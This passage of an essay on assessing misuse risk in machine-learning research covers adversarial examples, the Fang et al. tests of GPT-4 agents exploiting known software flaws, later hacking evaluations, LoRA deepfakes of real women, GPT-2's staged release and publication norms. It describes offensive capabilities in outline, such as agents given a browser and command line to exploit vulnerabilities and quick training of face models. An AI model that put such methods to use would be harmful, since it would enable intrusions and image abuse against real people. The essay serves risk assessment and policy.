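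*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examines eight prominent attacks described as real and finds that most lacked a malicious attacker, a plausible motive or any advantage over an easier route. One was a hat with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from face-recognition software but makes them conspicuous to other people. The risk is more serious if attackers can study their own copy of the product. Researchers who did this with the antivirus program Cylance found pieces of text that made it treat malware as harmless.

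Believing in an exaggerated threat has a price, because models trained to resist such attacks are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the simplest version of Raff and colleagues' calculation, every error costs the same and every attack fools an ordinary model. A resistant model is then worth having only if

loss of accuracy < accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks.

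If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is 0.95 percentage points. If there are no attacks, no loss is worth accepting.

The finding from early 2025 still seems to hold, but the newer evidence for it is thin. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others instead of reporting a new search. Demonstrations have become more realistic, though neither of the following two was an attack. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how Bill Swearingen drove a patterned car past a surveillance camera in August and reported that the pattern worked. His software had improved its patterns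 by trial and error over about 31 million tests, and his aim was to protect people's privacy. A month later, University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announced a research finding that black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

Attackers also need less access to the target than they once did. They can now compute an altered image on a freely downloadable model, and it will often fool commercial AI systems too. It is therefore fair to say that the danger was overstated for the first twelve years or so, but that judgment is a poor guide to systems that let AI take actions based on images.

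### Agents that exploited known software flaws

When someone discloses a software flaw, many users take weeks or longer to install the patch, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether AI could exploit such flaws without human help. They gave GPT-4 a web browser, web search, a command line and public descriptions of 15 flaws, and let it try to exploit each flaw five times on isolated copies of the software.

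| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the description, at least one success in five tries | 13 of 15 flaws (87%) |
| GPT-4 with the description, average success per try | 40% |
| GPT-4 without the description, correctly identified the flaw | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| GPT-4 without the description, exploited the flaw | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| GPT-3.5 and eight open models, with the description | 0 of 15 |

The 87% became the headline figure. Allowing five tries is reasonable, since an attacker can often retry, but readers also need the 40% to work out the cost. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still quotes the 87% without mentioning the five tries. It also describes the rival tools as commercial scanners, although Fang and colleagues tested two open-source ones.

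Those scanners also scored zero, which made GPT-4 look more remarkable than it was. Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the flaws, and the scanners are built to find flaws, not to exploit them without help. A skilled person with a web search would have been a better baseline. The cost comparison did include a hypothetical expert, who Fang and colleagues assumed would earn $50 an hour and need 30 minutes, or $25 per exploit. GPT-4 cost $3.52 a try and succeeded 40% of the time, which works out to $8.80 per exploit. If the expert needed only ten minutes, the human exploit would cost $8.33 and GPT-4 would no longer be cheaper.

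The 15 flaws were also not typical, because Fang and colleagues used only open-source software and left out flaws they could not reproduce. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's success rate would run from about 60% to 98%. GPT-4 could also search the web, and Fang and colleagues did not measure how much of its success depended on that. An agent that finds and adapts a published exploit is more useful to a beginner than to an attacker who can do the same search. At OpenAI's request, Fang and colleagues withheld the detailed instructions they had given GPT-4, which made it harder for others to check these points.

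Lukošiūtė and Swanda objected more broadly that success on hacking tasks does not measure risk. Fang and colleagues had themselves reported that GPT-4 exploited only one flaw when it wasn't given descriptions of them. It correctly identified five but failed to exploit four of those, so the descriptions evidently helped it exploit flaws as well as find them.

The gap did not last. The same research group reported in a follow-up that teams of agents could exploit some flaws without a description. By 2026 the leading models could find unknown flaws in real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports the results of tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category,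 "elite".

Models' ability to carry out whole attacks followed a similar course. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 16 for the next best model. The conditions were fairly easy, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. In Irregular's tests of whether a model can plan a complete attack, adapt and recover from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

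These tests differ too much from the one in 2024 for their results to be compared directly with the 7%. A more consistent measure is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate from February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold each year. Newer models then exceeded that trend. GPT-4 could not find flaws, but anyone who dismissed the 2024 paper for that reason would have badly misjudged the next three years.

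The prediction came true, but the paper on its own was not strong evidence for it. Suppose a reader in 2024 thought there was a 30% chance that AI agents would be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in real products within three years. If agents were going to reach that point, the chance of a result like GPT-4's by 2024 was perhaps 90%. If they were soon going to stop improving, the chance that one could already exploit open-source software with a description of the flaw and a web search was still perhaps 60%. The result was therefore only 1.5 times as likely in the first case, and should have raised the reader's estimate from 30% to about 39%.

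Testing GPT-4 on new flaws without published exploits, with web search switched off, would have measured its skill in 2024 more accurately, and repeating the test with each new model would have given a better forecast. GPT-3.5's score of zero in the same paper hinted at the trend. The agent was only 91 lines of code, and nearly all its skill came from the AI model. Anyone could improve such a method by plugging in a better model, so an estimate of its danger should cover a longer period and allow for better models.

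The paper probably gave attackers little help, because the later gains came from better AI models, and attackers would have benefited from those even if Fang and colleagues had never published. Access to the models matters more. In AISI's 2025 tests, freely downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking. AISI later found smaller gaps, but cautions that these do not show how soon downloadable models will match the best models' more recent jumps in ability.

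### Image generators that learn one person's face

An image generator can draw a woman on a beach, but not a particular woman whose face it hasn't learned. In 2021, researchers at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, mainly as a way to adapt large language models with fewer computing resources. The next year, researchers at Google introduced DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a subject, such as the user's dog, from a few photographs. Their inventors presented both methods as conveniences, and neither caused much public alarm.

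LoRA saves work by leaving the original model untouched. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Instead of retraining a whole matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much smaller ones:

new W = W + B × A.

If the weight matrix W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full retraining adjusts a million numbers. LoRA instead trains two smaller matrices, B (1,000 by 4) and A (4 by 1,000), which together hold 8,000 numbers. The user needs less memory and time, and can share the result as a small add-on to a model that other people already have.

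*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Nearly all of them aimed to produce realistic pictures of a real person, and 80% carried the LoRA tag. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues also sorted by hand a smaller set of models from Civitai and a second website, Hugging Face. About 2,080 of those depicted real people, 96% of whom were women.

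The victims included lesser-known people as well as film stars. More than a thousand of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The hundred most popular models accounted for just under 10% of the downloads, so interest was spread over many people. Some makers needed only 20 pictures of the person. According to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a keen gamer might own.

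The study counts models, and the number of images or victims is unknown. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of images. Not all the images are sexual. Only 0.2% of the models had the tag "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual images of real people on its site, so makers have a reason to hide that purpose. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models, and 14 of the hundred most popular depicted performers in pornography. One maker wrote that the training images had been mostly sexual. The count also leaves out models that people made for themselves or shared privately, which probably include most of those depicting classmates, colleagues and former partners.

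LoRA's use is easier to trace than that of most machine-learning papers, because users label their own models with the method's name. But the labels aren't enough to work out how much LoRA added to the harm, since people already made sexual deepfakes with Photoshop and face-swapping apps, and there were other ways to personalise an image generator. LoRA also did little for image abuse until the first good downloadable image generator, Stable Diffusion, came out in 2022. After a better one, Flux, came out in August 2024, the number of new celebrity models jumped, and by December almost 2,400 were appearing each month. LoRA and the image generators made each other more dangerous, so an assessor who considered either one alone would have underestimated its danger.

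Sexual deepfakes of women had been spreading for years, so the harm itself was no surprise. Reviewers of personalisation methods needed to ask how much easier these methods would make such images to produce. They could have tested this by giving a few people with ordinary computer skills 20 photographs of a consenting adult, and timing how long they took to produce a convincing, harmless picture of that person in a new setting. The same people could have done the task with a face-swapping app as the baseline. The test would have taken an afternoon and would not have required anyone to make a sexual image.

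### Did alarm follow the subject and harm the price?

| Case | Fear at publication | What was missing from the estimate | Outcome by December 2026 | Test that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules | New chemical weapons for anyone with a computer | Making and using the weapon | No publicly known use | Ask which steps defeated past programmes |
| Adversarial examples | Crashed cars, undetected malware | The rest of the system, and easier tricks | Demonstrations, no documented harm from the gradient-based kind | Let people attack a whole system by any method and record the full cost |
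| Known-flaws agent | AI that hacks by itself | Finding flaws without a description | AI models can now do it; little of that is due to the paper | Remove the web search and repeat with each new model |
| Image personalisation | Very little | Use on pictures of real people | Tens of thousands of models, millions of downloads | Time ordinary users on a harmless version |

The four cases suggest that people are alarmed by papers on frightening subjects, although the harm comes from methods that are cheap and easy to use. The first claim fits the cases well, since papers about poison, car crashes and hacking caused alarm and a tool for putting a pet dog into new pictures did not.

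Harm follows when a paper makes the whole attack cheaper or easier than the attacker's existing options. This is a better test than whether the paper's own method is cheap and easy, because the toxic-molecule exercise took only six hours on an old computer, yet someone with a list of molecules still has almost all the work ahead. Training a LoRA model takes perhaps 15 minutes on a good computer, and someone with a finished model of a woman's face then only has to type a description. Even an easy method may add little if the attacker already has an easier one. Computing a gradient takes little computing, for example, but blurring a logo takes even less effort.

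Even that rule has exceptions, such as the slow adoption of phishing emails written by language models. Four cases are also far too few to confirm a rule. Only one of them led to large-scale documented misuse that the method itself made easier, and a random guess at which method was easiest to abuse would have had a one-in-four chance of picking it. The actual judgement was made with hindsight, and it is easy to recognise a method as dangerously convenient once thousands of people have abused it.

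### Famous cases are not a sample

The pattern could come entirely from which papers became famous. Commentators remember papers that caused alarm, such as GPT-2, PassGAN and the withdrawn ransomware paper, or that led to harm, and forget the rest.

Suppose that of 10,000 papers, 100 cause alarm and 100 lead to serious misuse, with no connection between the two. About one paper would do both, leaving 199 memorable cases: 100 that caused alarm, of which 99 proved harmless, and 99 that caused no alarm but proved harmful. Anyone who studied only these cases would conclude that experts worry about exactly the wrong papers. Across all 10,000, however, 1% of the alarming papers and 1% of the rest led to misuse, so alarm predicted neither more misuse nor less.

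Nobody has counted the forgotten papers, so we don't know whether alarm is a good guide to danger. To find out, researchers could draw papers at random from several years of a large conference and trace what happened to each. The sample would have to be large. If 1% of papers lead to misuse, a sample of 300 would contain about three cases on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. Researchers could make the study more efficient by drawing extra papers from groups of interest, such as those released with an easy-to-use tool, and correcting for the oversampling in the analysis.

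Two people should first rate each paper for how frightening its subject is, how much the method costs to use and how many steps remain before any harm. They should work only from what was public at the time, without knowing the outcome. This will be hard for well-known methods. Anyone who has heard of LoRA deepfakes will rate LoRA as easy to abuse, so the researchers may have to replace each method's name with a plain description of what it does.

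## Deciding what to publish

Authors and editors have to decide whether to publish long before anyone can see how people use the paper. Even if they agree on how much the paper would help criminals, they may disagree about how much its benefits are worth, what defenders will do, or whether it matters that a rival is about to publish the same result. All of these disagreements came up in 2019, when OpenAI decided not to release its language model GPT-2 in full.

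### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. That February, OpenAI published a technical paper and a version 8% of the full size, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions. It knew that some researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

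In May the company adopted a staged release. Its report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that findings from the smaller versions would guide decisions about the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from three of the versions.

| Released in 2019 | Weights (millions) | Credibility score (out of 10) |
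|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | not reported |
| May | 355 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two scores as one reason to release the full model. That difference is the marginal gain over the previous stage, 0.19 points, but the gain over the May version is 0.84 points. Releasing a model in stages can therefore make each step look negligible even if the total gain is not.

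By then, people could download another version of the same size, which two master's students at Brown University had released in August. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news model, and their version did about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. OpenAI withheld its largest model for nine months, but this kept a comparable one from the public for only about six. The students worked from OpenAI's own description, so those six months are not an estimate of T, the time until an equivalent method would have appeared anyway.

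Other groups also held back. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and Hugging Face, a company, and the team behind Grover had adopted staged releases. A student in Munich announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But a single public release undid much of the effect of everyone else's restraint.

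Withholding a model also can't hide that someone has built it. In 2024 Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release, discussed a voice-cloning system that Microsoft had decided to keep private. He wrote in *Import AI 377* that showing something can be done sometimes does more to spread a technology than distributing the research.

OpenAI's monitoring and its partners' studies covered all three questions about misuse. On plausibility, a research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. On performance, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. On observed use, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" by November. It had seen some discussion of using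 GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and acknowledged it could not know of every threat.

The delay may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little misuse to prevent. The students' model had been public for more than two months without any known abuse. This slightly favours the second explanation, but criminals may need longer than that to adopt a tool.

Both sides felt that events had supported them. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits that includes OpenAI, called the staged release a useful experiment. Cohen argued that it had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because the work was easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. CSET found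 that many machine-learning researchers saw the staged release as a publicity stunt that damaged academic openness, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) used the case to argue for shared rules.

Five years later, Clark judged that every misuse OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly much later than expected and with much better systems. The team had asked what an equally skilled "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few such groups exist, and large-scale abuse began only once there were tools that anyone could use. He also regretted that OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news but not on impersonation or the other misuses it feared. There is little sign that the staged release protected anyone, though it produced some useful measurements and a public argument about norms.

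### From an estimate to a choice

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easy each version was to use, how soon others might replicate it, evidence of misuse, and demand from people with good uses for it. It did not publish how much weight it gave each factor, so an outsider who accepted all its facts could still reach a different decision.

Editors who agree about a paper's harm can still disagree about whether to publish it, as a rough calculation shows. In the invented example of the faster voice-cloning method, the paper adds eight thefts a year at $200,000 each, or $1.6 million of harm. Suppose the method also lets people who have lost their speech hold a natural conversation. An editor who values that and the other benefits at $3 million a year would publish the paper, and one who values them at $1 million would not.

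Editors can also restrict part of a release. That is worthwhile if

share of harm prevented × harm > share of benefit lost × benefit.

Suppose the authors release the code only to applicants who verify their identity, and this prevents 60% of the thefts, or $960,000 of harm. If the paperwork drives away 20% of the legitimate use, the restriction costs $600,000 on the more generous valuation and is worthwhile. If slow vetting drives away 40%, it costs $1.2 million and open release is better. The estimate of transfer is the same in both cases, so an assessor who has spent weeks on it should also spend a day finding out how long applicants would wait.

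People also disagree about how to weigh rare catastrophes. Suppose a biology paper has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to an epidemic that kills a million people, and would otherwise save 20 lives through better medicine. The expected loss is ten lives, so someone who compares only the averages would publish the paper, but someone who thinks society should give up some expected benefit to avoid irreversible disasters would not. A better estimate of transfer would not resolve their disagreement.

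### Does publication speed up repair?

Much of the case for open publication comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it, waits for a patch, and then publishes. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, and publication gives everyone a reason to install the patch. An army would gain much less by publishing a map of its minefields. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argued that openness helps the defenders of software because flaws are hard to keep secret and outsiders help to fix them.

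Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, released a rival language model in full and argued that people need access to such tools to guard against them, as in security research. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several months.

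Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a month is long enough only if someone can fix the problem in that time, and nobody can patch a social habit such as trusting a familiar voice. Some people proposed warning the public that more of what they read might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe object that constant suspicion is a burden and may also make people distrust true information.

The obvious technical fix for machine-written text was software to detect it. By November 2019, OpenAI had a detector that recognised about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and a website received a million articles, 1% of them machine-written. The detector would catch 9,500 machine-written articles but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flagged articles would be written by people. If it were 99.9% accurate on both kinds of text, fewer than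 one in ten would be. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and that its own detector was too weak to use alone. Publishing the detector also helped adversaries learn to evade it. Nine months of staged release had therefore not produced a reliable technical fix.

The security argument for delaying publication applies to some machine-learning papers. An assessor can test whether it applies by asking who would issue the fix, how long it would take, and how many of the people at risk would receive it. If a paper reveals a way past one company's spam filter, the company can fix the filter in weeks and protect all its users at once. If a paper is about voice cloning, every employer might have to make its own fix, which might take several years and reach only a minority of the people at risk. Delay is useful in the first case because defenders know what to do with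 the time. In the second case, someone should explain what defenders would do with the time before publication is delayed.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often argue that withholding a risky paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. A related argument is that the paper adds little to the existing literature. Marginal analysis counts both arguments, but Shevlane and Dafoe, who want researchers to choose a rule for the whole field, leave them out of the decision.

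A short lead over rivals reduces a paper's harm, but it reduces most of the benefits as well. Let h be the harm that the published method does each year, b the benefit, and T the number of years until a rival publishes. The net effect of publishing now is then

T × (b − h).

On the pessimistic valuation of the faster voice, b is $1 million and h is $1.6 million. Publishing now costs society $150,000 if a rival will publish in three months, and $1.2 million if the rival needs two years. The loss is smaller when a rival is close, but publishing first never produces a net gain.

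Authors may still gain from publishing, because the credit for being first does not shrink in the same way. If priority is worth $200,000 to them, they gain even with a lead of three months, while society loses. The formula assumes that harm and benefit build up steadily. But a paper that warns defenders of an attack already under way may do most of its good in the first few weeks, so even a short lead can be a reason to publish.

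The strength of Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is that it accounts for the combined effect of many such decisions, which can be large. Suppose twelve groups will reach the result one month apart. If the first group withholds it and the second publishes, the delay prevents $50,000 of net harm. If all twelve withhold it, they prevent $600,000 over the year. Each group's restraint would achieve little on its own, but if every group publishes for that reason, society loses the full $600,000.

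The rule's weakness is that a group which follows it alone gets only the $50,000. If each of the other eleven groups would hold back with probability q, the first group's restraint delays publication by an average of

1 + q + q² + … + q¹¹ months.

That is about two months if q is 0.5 and about seven if q is 0.9. A researcher who accepts the rule and one who prefers marginal analysis can therefore treat their disagreement as a factual one about how many of the others would follow. A journal policy or a shared norm can raise q, which is a reason to argue for one even where acting alone would be futile. But high compliance is fragile. If six groups each hold back with a probability of 80%, all six do so only about a quarter of the time, and the GPT-2 case showed how little it takes to end collective restraint.

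An assessor should include papers that are already public in the baseline, because attackers may have already learned from them. Ignoring these papers is harder to defend than ignoring what rivals might do next year, which a rule can still change. A second comparison with a fixed earlier baseline will catch a series of small advances without overstating any one of them.

### What conference review has changed

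Researchers also often argue that a paper adds nothing new when they write about the effects of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to require a statement of each paper's "broader impact", good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of these statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). One team wrote that its method improved on existing capabilities but did not introduce a radical new one, so it was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available to all. That may well have been true, but the passage does not compare the method with an existing tool.

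*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, for example by writing "not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The share was 25% for papers on theory and 1% for those on the social aspects of machine learning. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude because a statement can use the word "negative" to deny any negative effects.

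The statements were also more about technical merit than misuse. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample, 30% mentioned efficiency, 24% bias and 19% privacy, but only 6% mentioned effects on the media, such as fake news. An earlier survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, found that the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. Authors had little reason to spend longer, because the conference had said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and a frank account of possible misuse might worry a reviewer. A few teams took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

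In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring authors to discuss harms, and instead gave them a checklist and encouraged them to include a discussion. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found such a discussion in 32.9% of accepted papers. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, 14% mentioned malicious users and 11% proposed a way to reduce some harm. In 2.2%, the authors had put one into practice. If the sample was representative, about one accepted paper in 20 mentioned malicious users, and in fewer than one in 100 had the authors acted to reduce any harm.

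Ethics specialists reviewed papers that the ordinary reviewers flagged. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. Two-thirds recommended adding something, usually more discussion or documentation, and 6.3% recommended removing something, such as an example of an attack. In 14 reviews, the reviewer described the problem as common to the whole subfield, and some gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that never became public, so outsiders may be unable to study the strictest decisions. None of these studies measured whether review kept any tool away from a criminal.

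The current rules are similar. According to the NeurIPS handbook, the conference has a code of ethics that covers the effects of research on society and informs its checklist. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist, according to the checklist guidelines. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promised not to label flagged submissions publicly, and to let authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. ICML, another leading conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who see nothing to highlight can use a standard sentence. ACL, the main conference on language processing, has authors state on a checklist whether they have discussed the potential risks of their work.

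An editor needs to know how much harm a paper adds, but a checklist shows only whether its authors discussed harm. When a paper is flagged, a conference could ask its authors who is most likely to misuse it, what the best existing tool is and which step the paper makes easier, and then ask them to estimate p0 and p1. Their estimates would often be poor, but a reviewer can dispute a number more easily than a promise to be careful.

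*Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Campbell, 2021) describes a workshop on these problems that the Partnership on AI helped run at NeurIPS 2020. Later in 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to make discussing its consequences normal. Lab heads were to review those consequences earlier and praise people who identify them. The Partnership also asked conferences and journals to consider the consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

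Timing matters most of these, because machine-learning researchers often put papers online before any reviewer sees them. A conference withholds very little by rejecting a paper that is already online. Funders can change a project earlier, before it has produced anything that could leak. At Stanford University, researchers who apply to one major AI grant programme cannot receive the money until they have described their project's risks and discussed them with a panel, in a process called the Ethics and Society Review. The organisers reported that the review handled 41 proposals in its first year, that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt it had influenced the design of their project, and that all of those surveyed were willing to go through it again. These are the researchers' own opinions, and dual use was only one of the panel's concerns.

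### Tiered access and missing training data

Biologists have tried arrangements between full publication and secrecy. In October 2025, the journal Science published a study by Microsoft researchers and colleagues which found that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders had missed some toxic proteins redesigned by AI. Anyone can read the paper, but a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who applicants for access are, where they work and what they want to do.

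The case fits the computer-security model unusually well. Before publishing, the researchers worked with suppliers on software patches, which a limited number of companies had to install. Tiered access then let other specialists check the results without giving everyone the means to repeat them. Tiered access would be less useful for a paper whose main text contains the dangerous idea, or whose method an expert could rebuild in a week.

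The vetting also has to work. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic found it hard to judge intent, especially when skilled users hid their motives, and concluded that access would have to depend on evidence about a user's account and institution. But that could exclude an honest researcher at an unknown university and admit a dishonest one at a famous institute.

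Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model that learns patterns in DNA and can write new sequences. The institute left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants. Users can download the whole model without applying for access, but it contains much less information about the viruses that matter most for misuse.

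In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which a Stanford team used AI to design complete viruses that do not exist in nature. As Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, the viruses infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known ones, and the AI model was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. Such viruses might one day kill bacteria that resist antibiotics.

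Critics were more worried about what others might do with the model. It is openly available, and others have already trained it further for new tasks. Someone with a collection of animal-virus genomes could try to train it on the kind of data the developers left out. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, said that nobody should extend the work to viruses of more complex organisms without safeguards. He and his colleagues propose tiered access to training data, restricting data from which a model could learn how to make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease, or resist treatment.

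Whether the proposal would work depends on which data a model needs, and nobody has measured that. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that it is unclear whether a model would need data on flu viruses to recreate the 1918 pandemic strain, or could work it out from viruses in general. Restricting a small collection might be enough if the model needs the flu data, but otherwise the restriction would have to cover so much data that it would obstruct a lot of ordinary research. Researchers could investigate this safely by leaving one family of harmless viruses out of the training data and testing how well the model predicts that family.

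The published study also shows that a journal's decision can come too late to keep a method from becoming public. The team had put a preprint online in September 2025, eleven months before Science published the paper.

### American rules on dual-use research

The US government regulates some of this work through conditions on funding. A 2024 federal policy requires institutions that receive government money for the life sciences to review experiments that could make certain pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The policy only encourages oversight of purely computational work, including AI models that could help design such agents. In May 2025 a presidential order restricted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

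The order did not create a system for reviewing AI papers. In September 2026 Bettelheim and Owens wrote that a patchwork of laws and agencies oversees high-risk biology, and that the government's consultations with AI companies about risk are voluntary. Earlier that year, researchers from six universities warned that developers often released biological AI models without basic safety assessments. People who spoke to Pappas disagreed about the remedy. Tessa Alexanian, who works at the nonprofit that manages access to the Microsoft data, said that policymakers also fear stopping useful research. Berke thought American lawmakers were waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before acting.

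This leaves large gaps for machine-learning papers. A laboratory that uses federal money to breed a more infectious virus has to follow the rules, but a company that pays for its own work and never handles a pathogen may not need anyone's permission to publish a model for designing such a virus. In practice, the authors then estimate transfer themselves, although they have the most to gain from a low estimate. Asking someone outside the project to make a second estimate would be an easy precaution.

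### What restriction costs

Restricting access to a model or its code makes results harder to check. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to ask the GPT-2 team about details of its tests, and could not tell whether they had filtered their training data the way that team had. A reader who can't run a model has to accept the developers' account of how capable and how dangerous it is. Withholding code can also hide honest mistakes, such as the programming error in the first version of PassGAN.

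Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. In 2019 the best detectors of machine-written text were the language models that could write it, so people who wanted to build detectors needed the models that OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI gave four research organisations early access, but everyone else had to wait or find about $50,000 worth of computing to train their own, which was easier for a large company than for a small university or a charity that tracks disinformation.

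If only a few organisations can study a technology, outsiders also find it harder to hold them to account. Shevlane and Dafoe, who generally favour more caution, point out that openness lets people see what AI laboratories are working on. Their framework deliberately leaves out this benefit and others, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing. Clark, who once supported strong precautions, now also worries about government controls on AI, because governments rarely give up powers they have gained.

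Announcing that something has been withheld can also draw attention to it. Clark suspects that fewer groups would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because some of them wanted to prove the company wrong. His suspicion can't be tested, but the copies had lasting effects. The Brown students built a public substitute for OpenAI's secret training data, and people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). An author who leaves out a dangerous detail may do better to do so quietly and tell the editor, since a press release about the omission invites people to look for the detail.

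These drawbacks last as long as the restriction does, but the protection usually fades. Clark estimates that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at about $20. Even on Clark's figures, the cost fell by an average of almost two-thirds a year. If authors withhold a model because few attackers could afford to rebuild it, they should work out when that will stop being true, and either set a release date or find a better reason to withhold it.

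## A full assessment of one result, AI-written phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, giving away a password or sending money. Most phishing goes to thousands of people at once, but spear phishing targets one person, whom the criminal normally has to research first. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could do both the research and the writing. Few papers on misuse have this much evidence to assess. It includes their trial and cost estimates, a much larger trial by another team, and several years of crime statistics.

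### The trial and its comparisons

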